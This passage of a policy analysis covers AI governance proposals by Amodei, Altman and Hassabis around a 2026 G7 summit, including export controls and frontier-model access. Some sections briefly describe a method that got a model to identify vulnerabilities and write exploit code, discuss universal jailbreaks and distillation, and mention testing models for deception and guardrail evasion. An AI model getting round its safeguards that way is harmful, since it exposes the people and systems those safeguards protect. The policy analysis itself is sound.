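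RealClearPolicy made the usual objection that cutting Chinese firms off from Western suppliers under President Biden pushed them to build their own supply chain. Anthropic replied that Beijing had started its large state chip programmes years before the export controls, and that Chinese manufacturers were still struggling. It also quoted an executive at a Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow the country's progress towards self-sufficiency.

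Both sides could be right, because controls could hold China back until 2028 and still leave it with a chip industry that no longer needs foreign parts by the late 2030s. Amodei can accept this because he expects the decisive period to be over by then. Someone who thinks powerful AI is fifteen years away has much more reason to worry about creating a self-sufficient competitor.

China also has advantages that a chip ban would not remove. One participant's notes from the lunch, seen by POLITICO, recorded fears that China was becoming a real competitor, partly because it had the energy to build the most powerful models. A day earlier, experts had warned that the G7 countries relied on Chinese energy supply chains (Osmonbekov, 2026). If the coalition refused to trade critical components with China, Beijing could do the same in return.

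A different objection is that a closed group of countries cannot manage a worldwide danger. Ryan (2026) made it four days before the lunch in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a direct reply to Amodei's essay. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. To prevent one, governments need to see what laboratories are doing in the countries they trust least, and those countries are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan noted that Amodei kept comparing AI to nuclear weapons but overlooked how governments had controlled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections included rivals as well as allies.

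Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but in January he made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and argues that they will go better if the United States has a large lead. It believes a close race pushes companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. The physicist Max Tegmark argued against the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, writing that if the United States fights China in a race to artificial general intelligence, "the only winners will be machines".

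The main disagreement is about how China would respond to falling behind. Amodei expects it eventually to bargain, but it might instead hurry, cut corners on safety and hide what it is doing. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, which Quartz described as a competing framework. This is slight evidence that Beijing was willing to talk, but on terms very different from those of a coalition that it could join only after changing its system of government.

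Amodei later clarified how far the exclusion should go. In July, during a dispute over open models, which anyone can download and run, he published a blog post denying that Anthropic had called for a ban on them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), he called less capable open models "a public good" and wrote that forbidding American companies to use Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. But he still wanted tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian states. The distinction is sensible because governments can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas they can stop a shipment of chips.

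### The commercial motive

Nusca observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had the same incentive, because each wanted a stable market for selling to the G7 governments. RealClearPolicy was blunter, writing that chip sales to China were bad for Anthropic and not for the country or humanity. Much of Anthropic's own paper supports the suspicion of commercial self-interest. One of its three recommendations is to promote exports of American AI, and Anthropic hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies have almost no customers outside a few autocracies.

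Anthropic can answer that it has given up business for the same cause. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that were majority-owned from China or another restricted region. He said no other frontier developer had done this. Anthropic did give up business, but a company would also do this if it expected to earn more from governments that valued its loyalty.

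Amodei's proposals on testing are better evidence that he was not merely looking for customers. In the June essay, he wanted the coalition to coordinate mandatory tests, under which governments could block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. CNBC's source did not mention him asking for this at the lunch, so the leaders may have heard more about the parts of the plan that would help his company than about the part that would restrain it.

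## What Altman backed and what he proposed instead

Altman backed Amodei's call for democracies to work together, but no account shows him backing the US-led coalition. National Technology News, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that he supported the plea not to splinter, and Financial News wrote that he had backed Amodei's remarks. Neither quotes his words of support, and he does not mention Amodei in the published excerpts of his speech.

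The appeal was broad enough for a rival to support. Altman could agree that democracies should unite, and that advanced AI should stay out of hostile hands, without accepting joint control of who may use frontier models or a chip trade that excludes China. CNBC's sources named only Amodei and Hassabis as asking for a US-led coalition, and The Next Web listed Altman's international forum as a separate proposal.

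Altman's silence about chips is weak evidence that he disagreed with Amodei. Fifteen days before the lunch, OpenAI had asked Washington in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) to strengthen export controls and "close known loopholes", much as Amodei wanted. It had also asked democracies to develop compatible safety rules and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. The two companies agreed on more than the reports from Évian suggest, but OpenAI did not propose that allied governments decide together who could use a frontier model.

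### Cyber defence for every country in the room

Alongside his support, Altman made one concrete offer, saying that cyber defence tools should go to all the countries in the room, according to the Financial Times. Taken literally, that included partner countries such as Egypt and Kenya as well as the G7 members.

OpenAI already had a security model to give them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It had released the model in April through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that vets users before giving them more capable tools. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company had demonstrated the model to about 50 US government specialists and briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Only three of those countries were at the lunch, so Altman was suggesting a much wider group. OpenAI said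 its safeguards still blocked vetted users from stealing passwords, spreading malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

The offer also reflected a disagreement with Anthropic about how to release such models. Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations use Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI argued for "responsible, trusted access" on a larger scale and told Nextgov/FCW that defenders had to move faster than their adversaries could adapt (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but it is also a sales pitch, since Altman was offering governments a type of product that his main competitor had just had to withdraw.

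Altman could not keep the promise without Washington's consent. A cyber defence model is a frontier model with some restrictions loosened, so supplying it to Egyptian or Kenyan officials would give foreigners abilities like those that had prompted the June directive. He acknowledged the constraint when he told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law. Two weeks later, OpenAI had agreed to release its next models, GPT-5.6, first to government-approved partners, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

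### Altman's speech

In the excerpts that OpenAI released, Altman focused mainly on who should make decisions about AI. He said the question of whether AI is useful "has been settled", and that he expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. He therefore urged governments, in the line most reports quoted, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

His reason, as AFP reported in The Star, was that technologists know a lot about AI but "don't have any special wisdom about humanity". An engineer can measure how often a model helps someone break into a computer, but has no more authority than any other voter to decide whether a country should accept that risk in exchange for better software. This distinction between technical and political questions is sound but hard to maintain in practice. Governments depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the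 models, so a company influences the political choice when it decides which dangers to measure.

Altman proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give nations a place to cooperate. In the excerpts, he did not ask for the forum to have the power to forbid anything.

Altman then said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty", according to Axios. He said everyone on Earth should benefit from AI and work out for themselves how to use it. This position depended on guardrails, but in the released passages he did not say which ones would be enough or who would judge whether they were working. If the forum made that judgement, it would have far more power than his three functions suggest.

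According to one account of the lunch, Altman described "a threat more insidious than the technical risks", namely that real dangers might become "the justification for concentrating power in the hands of the few". The account presented his position as a rejection of Amodei's coalition, but Altman names no one in the quoted passages. They could apply equally to a White House that keeps the best models for Americans or to a laboratory that decides alone who deserves them.

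Altman had made this point before the lunch. In February, he told a summit in India that centralising power over AI risked ruin, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he returned to it in August. By September he was criticising "doomerism" used to gain power or control, though he also told Axios that blind optimism was bad (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

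The worry is legitimate, because governments sometimes keep emergency powers after an emergency ends. But it does not show that any particular restriction is unnecessary, since a danger can be both real and politically convenient. Wide access would also not be enough to disperse power, because a few executives could still decide how to train a model used by a billion people, what it refuses to do and when to replace it.

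### How the international forum would work

Altman gave more detail on 1 July in an article for the Financial Times. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. According to the Arabic version of the article, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), a country would become a member by following the forum's rules. Companies there would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return would get dependable access to advanced systems. He suggested starting with the countries at Évian, and warned that without common standards the only option left would be strict limits, perhaps imposed by each country on its own.

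The forum might, for example, change how governments test models. Suppose OpenAI wants to sell a new model in the United States, France and Japan. Each government might insist on its own tests for the same danger. Under an agreement, the three countries would first settle on a common test, such as whether the model can carry out a simulated attack on a company's network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, might then run it once and write a report. French and Japanese experts would check that the report met the standard and accept the result instead of repeating the work. Each government could still decide how much risk to allow.

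Such a report would have to be very specific. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the exact system, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the resources available. These details matter because two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gave it fewer attempts. Axios reported that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in five, an evaluator who lets it try once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, while one who lets it try ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success.

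A shared test would help poorer countries most, since a country like Kenya is unlikely to build an institute that can examine every new American model. It would also help OpenAI, which could enter many markets after a single test. Some of the necessary arrangements already exist. OpenAI lets both CAISI and the British institute test its models, and it helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check.

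The Institute for Security and Technology, which reviewed OpenAI's June paper line by line, pointed out that experts have not agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the risk that people lose control of it. A forum that set standards before such methods existed might give several governments the same false reassurance. SiliconANGLE added that inspectors can see little of what happens inside a data centre, whereas they can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant. This is a bigger problem for models trained in secret than for those that companies submit for testing.

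Altman's July article also changed the forum's purpose. Its third function at Évian two weeks earlier had been cooperation among nations, but now it was to make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Lehane had hinted at this on the day of the lunch by telling reporters that common standards might help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). This is a form of structured access, which Amodei had asked for, but Altman would let countries qualify through their conduct, whereas Amodei wanted to begin with democracies and exclude China. Under either plan, a country that refused the rules would presumably lose access to the technology.

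### Whether Évian was a change of mind

Altman had been proposing international bodies for AI since at least 2023. In May of that year, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The new agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how companies deployed their models. Governments could look for such projects by tracking computing and energy use. The three men also suggested that the world might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year.

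By July 2024 Altman was writing more about rivalry. In a Washington Post article, he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition of like-minded countries" and said there was "no third option" besides a democratic or an authoritarian future for AI. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, summarised his four steps. The coalition would protect its lead with better security, build many more data centres and power plants, set rules on exports and foreign investment, and find new ways to agree on global norms. An agency like the IAEA was now only one option for agreeing on norms. Another was to link the safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, and to create a fund that countries accepting democratic rules could use to pay for computing power.

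Altman published that article three months before Amodei described his entente strategy, and it is closer to Amodei's proposal at Évian than to Altman's own speech there. Both men wanted the United States to lead a group of democracies and to use access to AI to attract new members. But even then, Altman insisted on continuing to talk to China.

Altman had not, however, abandoned his earlier views by June 2026. In February he had told the summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, Lehane suggested a similar body, which would connect CAISI with foreign safety institutes under American leadership and include China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The forum Altman described at Évian mostly combined these ideas.

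One change concerned China. After the lunch, Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", and Altman did not mention China in his July article, although he praised the IAEA for beginning during the Cold War. This may be because White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and Altman had Trump beside him when he spoke.

The more important change was in the body's powers. The authority he proposed in 2023 could restrict a model's deployment, while the forum at Évian could only set standards, analyse and host discussions. In India he had said that true superintelligence might be only a few years away, so on his own forecast governments had less time to strengthen a weak institution than they had in 2023. That makes it harder to defend the forum as a sensible first step, as Altman might, on the grounds that the earlier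 plan was for superintelligence, which did not yet exist. He seemed to recognise part of the problem in July, when he wrote that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against "unsafe racing", but he did not explain how it would stop a company that ignored it.

### OpenAI's record on regulation

Altman's appeal to governments invited suspicion because he runs one of the companies they would regulate. TechRound thought his best-known line "sounded humble and probably wasn't", and compared it to building something and then asking others to be responsible for it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the executives' proposals for standards "obviously self-serving". AI companies lose money when countries adopt different rules, and purely technical standards might let governments appear to act without controlling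 what the companies do. Brookings still advised the G7 to accept the offer, provided the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them.

In its June paper, OpenAI supported yearly independent audits, whistleblower protections and penalties for breaking safety rules. It also opposed "blanket safe harbors", laws that would shield developers from liability for severe harm. The charge that the company wanted to escape responsibility is therefore only partly fair.

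The same paper is in tension with Altman's speech, however. Two weeks before he urged governments not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories, OpenAI had asked to keep the most consequential decision, whether to release a model. It wanted CAISI to test the most capable models before release, but said the agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI had a practical reason, because CAISI still lacked the staff and money for a larger role and a slow agency might delay useful products. That is a good reason to build up the agency before giving it a veto, but a weaker reason never to give it one. Amodei, by contrast, wanted governments to be able to stop a release.

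Critics can also point to OpenAI's lobbying. Nguyen reports in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* that the company asked the White House in March 2025 to free AI companies from state laws. That year it also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode over his work on California's AI safety law, SB 53. In a news article that Encode AI (2026) posted, Calvin said OpenAI had worked to weaken both SB 53 and a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. He also said it had helped weaken New York's RAISE Act by pressing New York's governor to align it with California's law. Calvin is an opponent with a grievance, but his account fits the company's stated preference for similar rules everywhere.

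By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was publicly supporting both laws and a third in Illinois, SB 315. The laws require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, submit to independent checks. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would pass matching laws until Congress adopted a national one. OpenAI's support put it at odds with a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI had also called in May for compulsory federal testing, while the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary scheme.

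Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, helped fund Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political action committees that Fortune (2025) said would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. The network spent heavily against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost his congressional primary, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The network later endorsed the act. OpenAI replied that it had given nothing to any such committee and that employees' donations were their own affair. A legislator deciding whether to regulate OpenAI would still have had good reason to notice that its president was helping to pay for the network's advertisements, though his money doesn't prove company policy, particularly as the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz each gave $25 million.

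The company still wanted a federal law to override state laws on the same dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could cancel the state rules immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. An international forum could also leave a period without working tests if its members gave up their own before the shared ones worked.

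## Who should have access to the most capable models

Amodei and Altman differed most clearly over which countries should have access to frontier models. Manthorpe, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Amodei wanted the US-led coalition to control access and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. In the excerpts OpenAI released, Altman wanted everyone on Earth to benefit once guardrails were in place. Manthorpe presented the choice as one between containment and broad access, and wrote that Altman had rejected Amodei's plan.

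In practice the two men's policies overlapped. Altman's condition about guardrails implies a period of limited access, and OpenAI was already vetting the users of its cyber defence model. Amodei did not want to keep models from allies. Before the June directive, Anthropic had let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries" use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to a company statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Anthropic had also put Fable 5 on general sale once it thought the filters were good enough, much as Altman recommended.

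### Where the two positions part

Amodei and Altman would both give a French bank access to a new frontier model, perhaps after some checks, but they would probably treat Egypt's water authority differently. Altman's offer of cyber defence tools covered Egypt, which could also earn wider access by following his forum's rules. Amodei's coalition would start with democracies, so Egypt might wait a long time for access.

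The Shenzhen company is a harder case. Anthropic already refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies. Altman's phrase "everyone on Earth" seems to include the Shenzhen company's staff, but the excerpts contain nothing about serving China, and OpenAI had just asked the US government for tighter chip controls.

The disagreement stems from differing views of what guardrails can achieve. If the main danger is that people will use a model to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, good guardrails remove most of the reason for restricting access, and Altman's conclusion follows. But Amodei also feared that AI would determine which countries were strongest. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a hostile state's engineers from using the same model to write software or plan factories, so in his view even perfect guardrails would leave a reason to exclude China.

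Both positions are incomplete. Altman did not explain why it would be safe for a hostile army to use very powerful systems for ordinary work. Amodei has written that he wants China to have the benefits of AI in medicine, but he has not explained how a hospital in Shenzhen would get them if American laboratories refused to deal with it. The hospital could perhaps use older or weaker models, and Amodei's defence in July of less capable open models suggests that answer.

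A practical argument for Altman's position is that renting models to countries Washington distrusts gives it influence that a ban would give up. Customers who use a model over the internet depend on the supplier, who can watch for abuse and cut off the service. But Chinese laboratories had already used this kind of access for distillation, which supports Amodei's position.

### What the allies wanted

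The allied leaders' more immediate complaint was that Washington had just treated them like its enemies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* identified the failure to distinguish allies from adversaries as the most significant thing about the June directive.

Macron told reporters after the lunch that it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he criticised the directive as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday reported. He said he had pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He argued partly on commercial grounds, warning that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. A French bank that builds its security around Fable 5 has to plan for losing it overnight, so it may pay less or choose a weaker model from a supplier it trusts. Macron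 promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. But he was closer to Amodei than to Altman on authoritarian countries, saying that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI from them.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to "mutual interest". According to The National, she said that Europe and America used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems, so both would gain if European companies could safely use the best models. Banking is one example. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that experts feared Mythos could greatly strengthen attacks on banks, yet no European bank had been able to use it. A flaw that a German bank fails to find may also cost the American banks that trade with it.

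The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, came closest to Altman's language when he said the potential of the new technologies "should be available for all countries". He also wanted close coordination with Washington and said Europe had to catch up. In posts from the day of the lunch, published on the Indian prime minister's official site (PM India, 2026), Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access, but his specific request was that all democratic countries have "such AI models". The posts make it more likely that he pressed for access at the lunch without naming the directive.

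*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article on the American site Human Events that repeats a New York Post story, reports that Starmer sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. If so, he was bargaining separately from the other allies, the kind of splintering Amodei had warned against. At the lunch, according to Manthorpe, Starmer said governments would lose public consent if they could not protect children and free speech while they advanced AI.

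Other participants wanted to depend less on American models. Carney said in Dublin, on his way to the summit, that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Chan noted that Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Gomez, whose company Cohere might benefit from such a plan, told the leaders that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. AI companies from every member country were invited, and the G7 Research Group inferred from this that the other governments saw dependence on the United States as a liability.

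While others blamed Washington, Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, told POLITICO that US officials "were pushed and forced to take action" because Anthropic had advertised how good its models were at finding flaws. He has a point, since a company that calls its product too dangerous for general release should expect a government to agree. But this does not explain why the government should trust any American with the product and no Canadian.

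### The trusted partners scheme

Diplomats at Évian discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The Financial Times reported the idea first. Three diplomatic sources then described it to Rose and colleagues, and one of them said that delegates had raised it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of Monday's opening dinner. Partners would have access to frontier models from companies such as Anthropic, and the G7 countries could use them to strengthen their cyber defences.

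One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If France qualified as a country, Anthropic might be free to serve anyone French, including people nobody had checked. If only a French bank and a French electricity company qualified, officials could examine each of them, but the rest of the country would get no access. The second version would have resembled Project Glasswing, through which about 200 firms had access to Mythos by June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The main change would have been that the US government, as well as Anthropic, decided who got access.

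Al Majalla expected that partners would have to accept American conditions on use and oversight, as foreign buyers of advanced chips already do. It thought this would divide the West, with some allies getting broad access, others limited access, and some none. This would be the structured access Amodei had asked for, except that Washington would set the terms alone instead of agreeing them with a coalition.

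The leaders do not appear to have agreed on any part of the scheme. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) said Macron was leading talks to "explore" the idea on the day of the lunch, and diplomats told The National that the conversations were "delicate and evolving". B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters, said the leaders promised in a joint statement to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but had only discussed the scheme. Since none of the nine statements Macron listed covered frontier models, any such promise must have been very general. Al Majalla overstated the scheme's status when it said it "was presented as a summit compromise".

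American officials gave mixed signals. One told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", while another told the New York Post that exempting a country would be "completely illogical". The second official had a point if the worry was that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, since a British user could do so as easily as a Brazilian one. But so could an American, and the directive did not cover Americans. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model, so the objection is stronger against the directive than against a scheme that examines each organisation.

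### How the June directive ended

Washington withdrew the directive in two steps. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He used the phrase from Évian, but these partners were in the United States. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that they numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. People familiar with the negotiations told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei had reduced friction by largely staying out of the talks. Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, met Lutnick instead.

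Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the technical part of the settlement. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also tried the same tasks on weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do everything in the Amazon report. If Anthropic's test was fair, the directive had denied America's allies an ability they could have got from a Chinese model.

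The government kept its power to reimpose the ban. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) listed the conditions in a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", and the description still applied after 30 June. Officials also remained worried about the technology. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

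Foreign users of Mythos 5 fared worse than users of Fable 5. By 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. An update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those partners. Bove's conclusion that the settlement restored the earlier status quo may therefore be wrong for foreign organisations.

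Each man could find support in this outcome. Fable 5 followed Altman's sequence, in which the developer improves the guardrails and then releases the model to the public. Access to Mythos 5 was limited to approved users, as Amodei preferred. Both products use the same underlying model, so a developer can evidently sell a guarded version widely while keeping a less guarded one for organisations it has checked. That makes the choice between restricted and broad access less stark than it sounded at the lunch. However, the decision was the Commerce Department's, and no coalition of democracies or international forum took part in it.

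OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages after a similar intervention, a request from the administration. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote on X on 26 June. His speech had allowed for limits before general release, and he accepted this one, but he had not chosen who would apply it.

The affair also exposed a weakness in his phrase about guardrails being "in place", because nobody had agreed how good they must be. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon method would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared score might have kept Fable 5 online in June, but how high a score justifies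 cutting off a country would still be a political question.

### What allies received afterwards

In the following months, Washington offered its allies more of a role in the AI supply chain than a right to use the models. On 25 and 26 June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

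Pax Silica resembles the trade part of Amodei's proposed coalition, and it included the Netherlands, which had been absent at Évian. But its declaration is not binding, and one of its new members, Kazakhstan, would have difficulty qualifying for a coalition reserved for democracies. Tanner and colleagues report nothing to suggest that members gained access to frontier models.

In November, the United States and eight partners made a smaller agreement to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which summarised the Financial Times. This also favours Amodei's position, since a limited group is acting together against a common adversary. But Macron and von der Leyen had asked for sharing, and protecting a technology together does not oblige its owner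 to share it.

Countries outside these groups could turn to China. In July, 29 of them signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva the same month, Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. In consultations before the meeting, governments had given top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups had prioritized safety. These events lend some support to Altman's case for broad access, because a country that cannot qualify for American models may accept a Chinese offer. But signing the Shanghai agreement does not commit a country to Chinese models, and some of the 29 might have signed even if Washington had offered generous access to American ones.

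### Chips for China, and talks with it

The clearest victory for Amodei's approach was Washington's restriction on the remote use of chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all remote access to Nvidia chips.

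If Moonshot is right, controls on computing power can slow a capable competitor, as Amodei had argued. But the rule does little to undermine Altman's position, since his company also wanted tighter chip controls. It limits China's ability to build frontier models but doesn't settle whether Chinese people should be able to use American ones, the question on which he and Amodei disagree most.

Axios reported in September that, after a summit with China, the United States had announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent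 said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement included this agreement.

The talks fit badly with the word "isolate", since the country that would lead Amodei's coalition was negotiating directly with its main adversary. However, Anthropic had always made room for safety talks with China, and the reports do not suggest that Trump offered Xi access to American models. The talks would help Altman more if they produced guardrails that both countries could check, because his condition for broad access would then be closer to being met in China too. Amodei would still want the Chinese government to give up AI-powered repression first.

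### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Amodei's case depends on how long restrictions can keep Chinese models behind American ones. Researchers can measure this by running the tests used on Mythos 5 on each new Chinese model. If the gap widens under the November rule, the democracies will have gained time to repair their software and strengthen their defences. If a Chinese laboratory matches Mythos 5 within a few months and lets anyone download its model, controlling access to the American model will have achieved little, and the allies who went without it will have borne much of the burden.

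Altman's case depends on whether guardrails last. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and each year without one would make it easier to defend selling such models almost everywhere. A universal jailbreak of a widely available model would badly weaken his case, because it would show that a country that meets his condition can stop meeting it from one day to the next.

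To assess Amodei's worry about national power, governments would need to know how much stronger a rival state becomes when its engineers and officials use a rented American model for ordinary work. Guardrail tests cannot measure this, and neither Amodei nor Altman has offered evidence on it. If the effect is small, there is little reason to refuse the software company in Shenzhen. If it is large, governments would still have to decide whether refusing the city's hospitals as well is justified.

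## Who should write and enforce the rules

Before governments can decide who may use a frontier model, someone must judge how dangerous it is and someone must have the power to act on that judgement. Amodei wanted governments to hold that power. Altman wanted an international forum to set the tests, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a technical body that the AI companies would largely pay for. Hassabis's plan drew less attention on the day than his rivals' speeches, but within five weeks Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a very similar plan.

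### Hassabis's standards body

At the lunch, Hassabis called for "a body that increases trust". Manthorpe reported that Hassabis meant an international technical standards body, led by the United States and supported by the leading laboratories, that could adapt its standards every quarter as new risks became clear. Brookings quoted him as hoping it would work in "close cooperation with the international democratic community". Hassabis said he had already been working on the idea.

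Hassabis published the details four weeks later, on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry funds FINRA, which writes rules for brokers, inspects their businesses, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

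The AI version would begin with much less power. The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not people could download it. The developer would voluntarily hand the model over up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceived people or tried to get round its guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading AI laboratories.

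The quarterly revisions make sense because models improve so fast that a test can become too easy within months, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to retire old tests and eventually write new ones that the laboratories had not seen. But international standards organisations usually take years to agree on a single document, and seven or more governments could hardly approve new tests every three months. In practice, the American body would probably write the tests and other countries would adopt them.

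The body would also depend on the companies it tested for most of its money and for help designing its first tests. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis envisaged a board with an independent majority. In his published plan, he commits only to including independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. He had a practical reason for relying on the industry's money, since testing frontier models requires expensive computers and people whom the laboratories also want to hire.

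Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have hacking abilities like today's, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, and that no government could then control them. His plan would do little about this, because if a Chinese company posted such a model online without submitting it to the standards body, the body could declare it unfit for the American market, but people could still download it.

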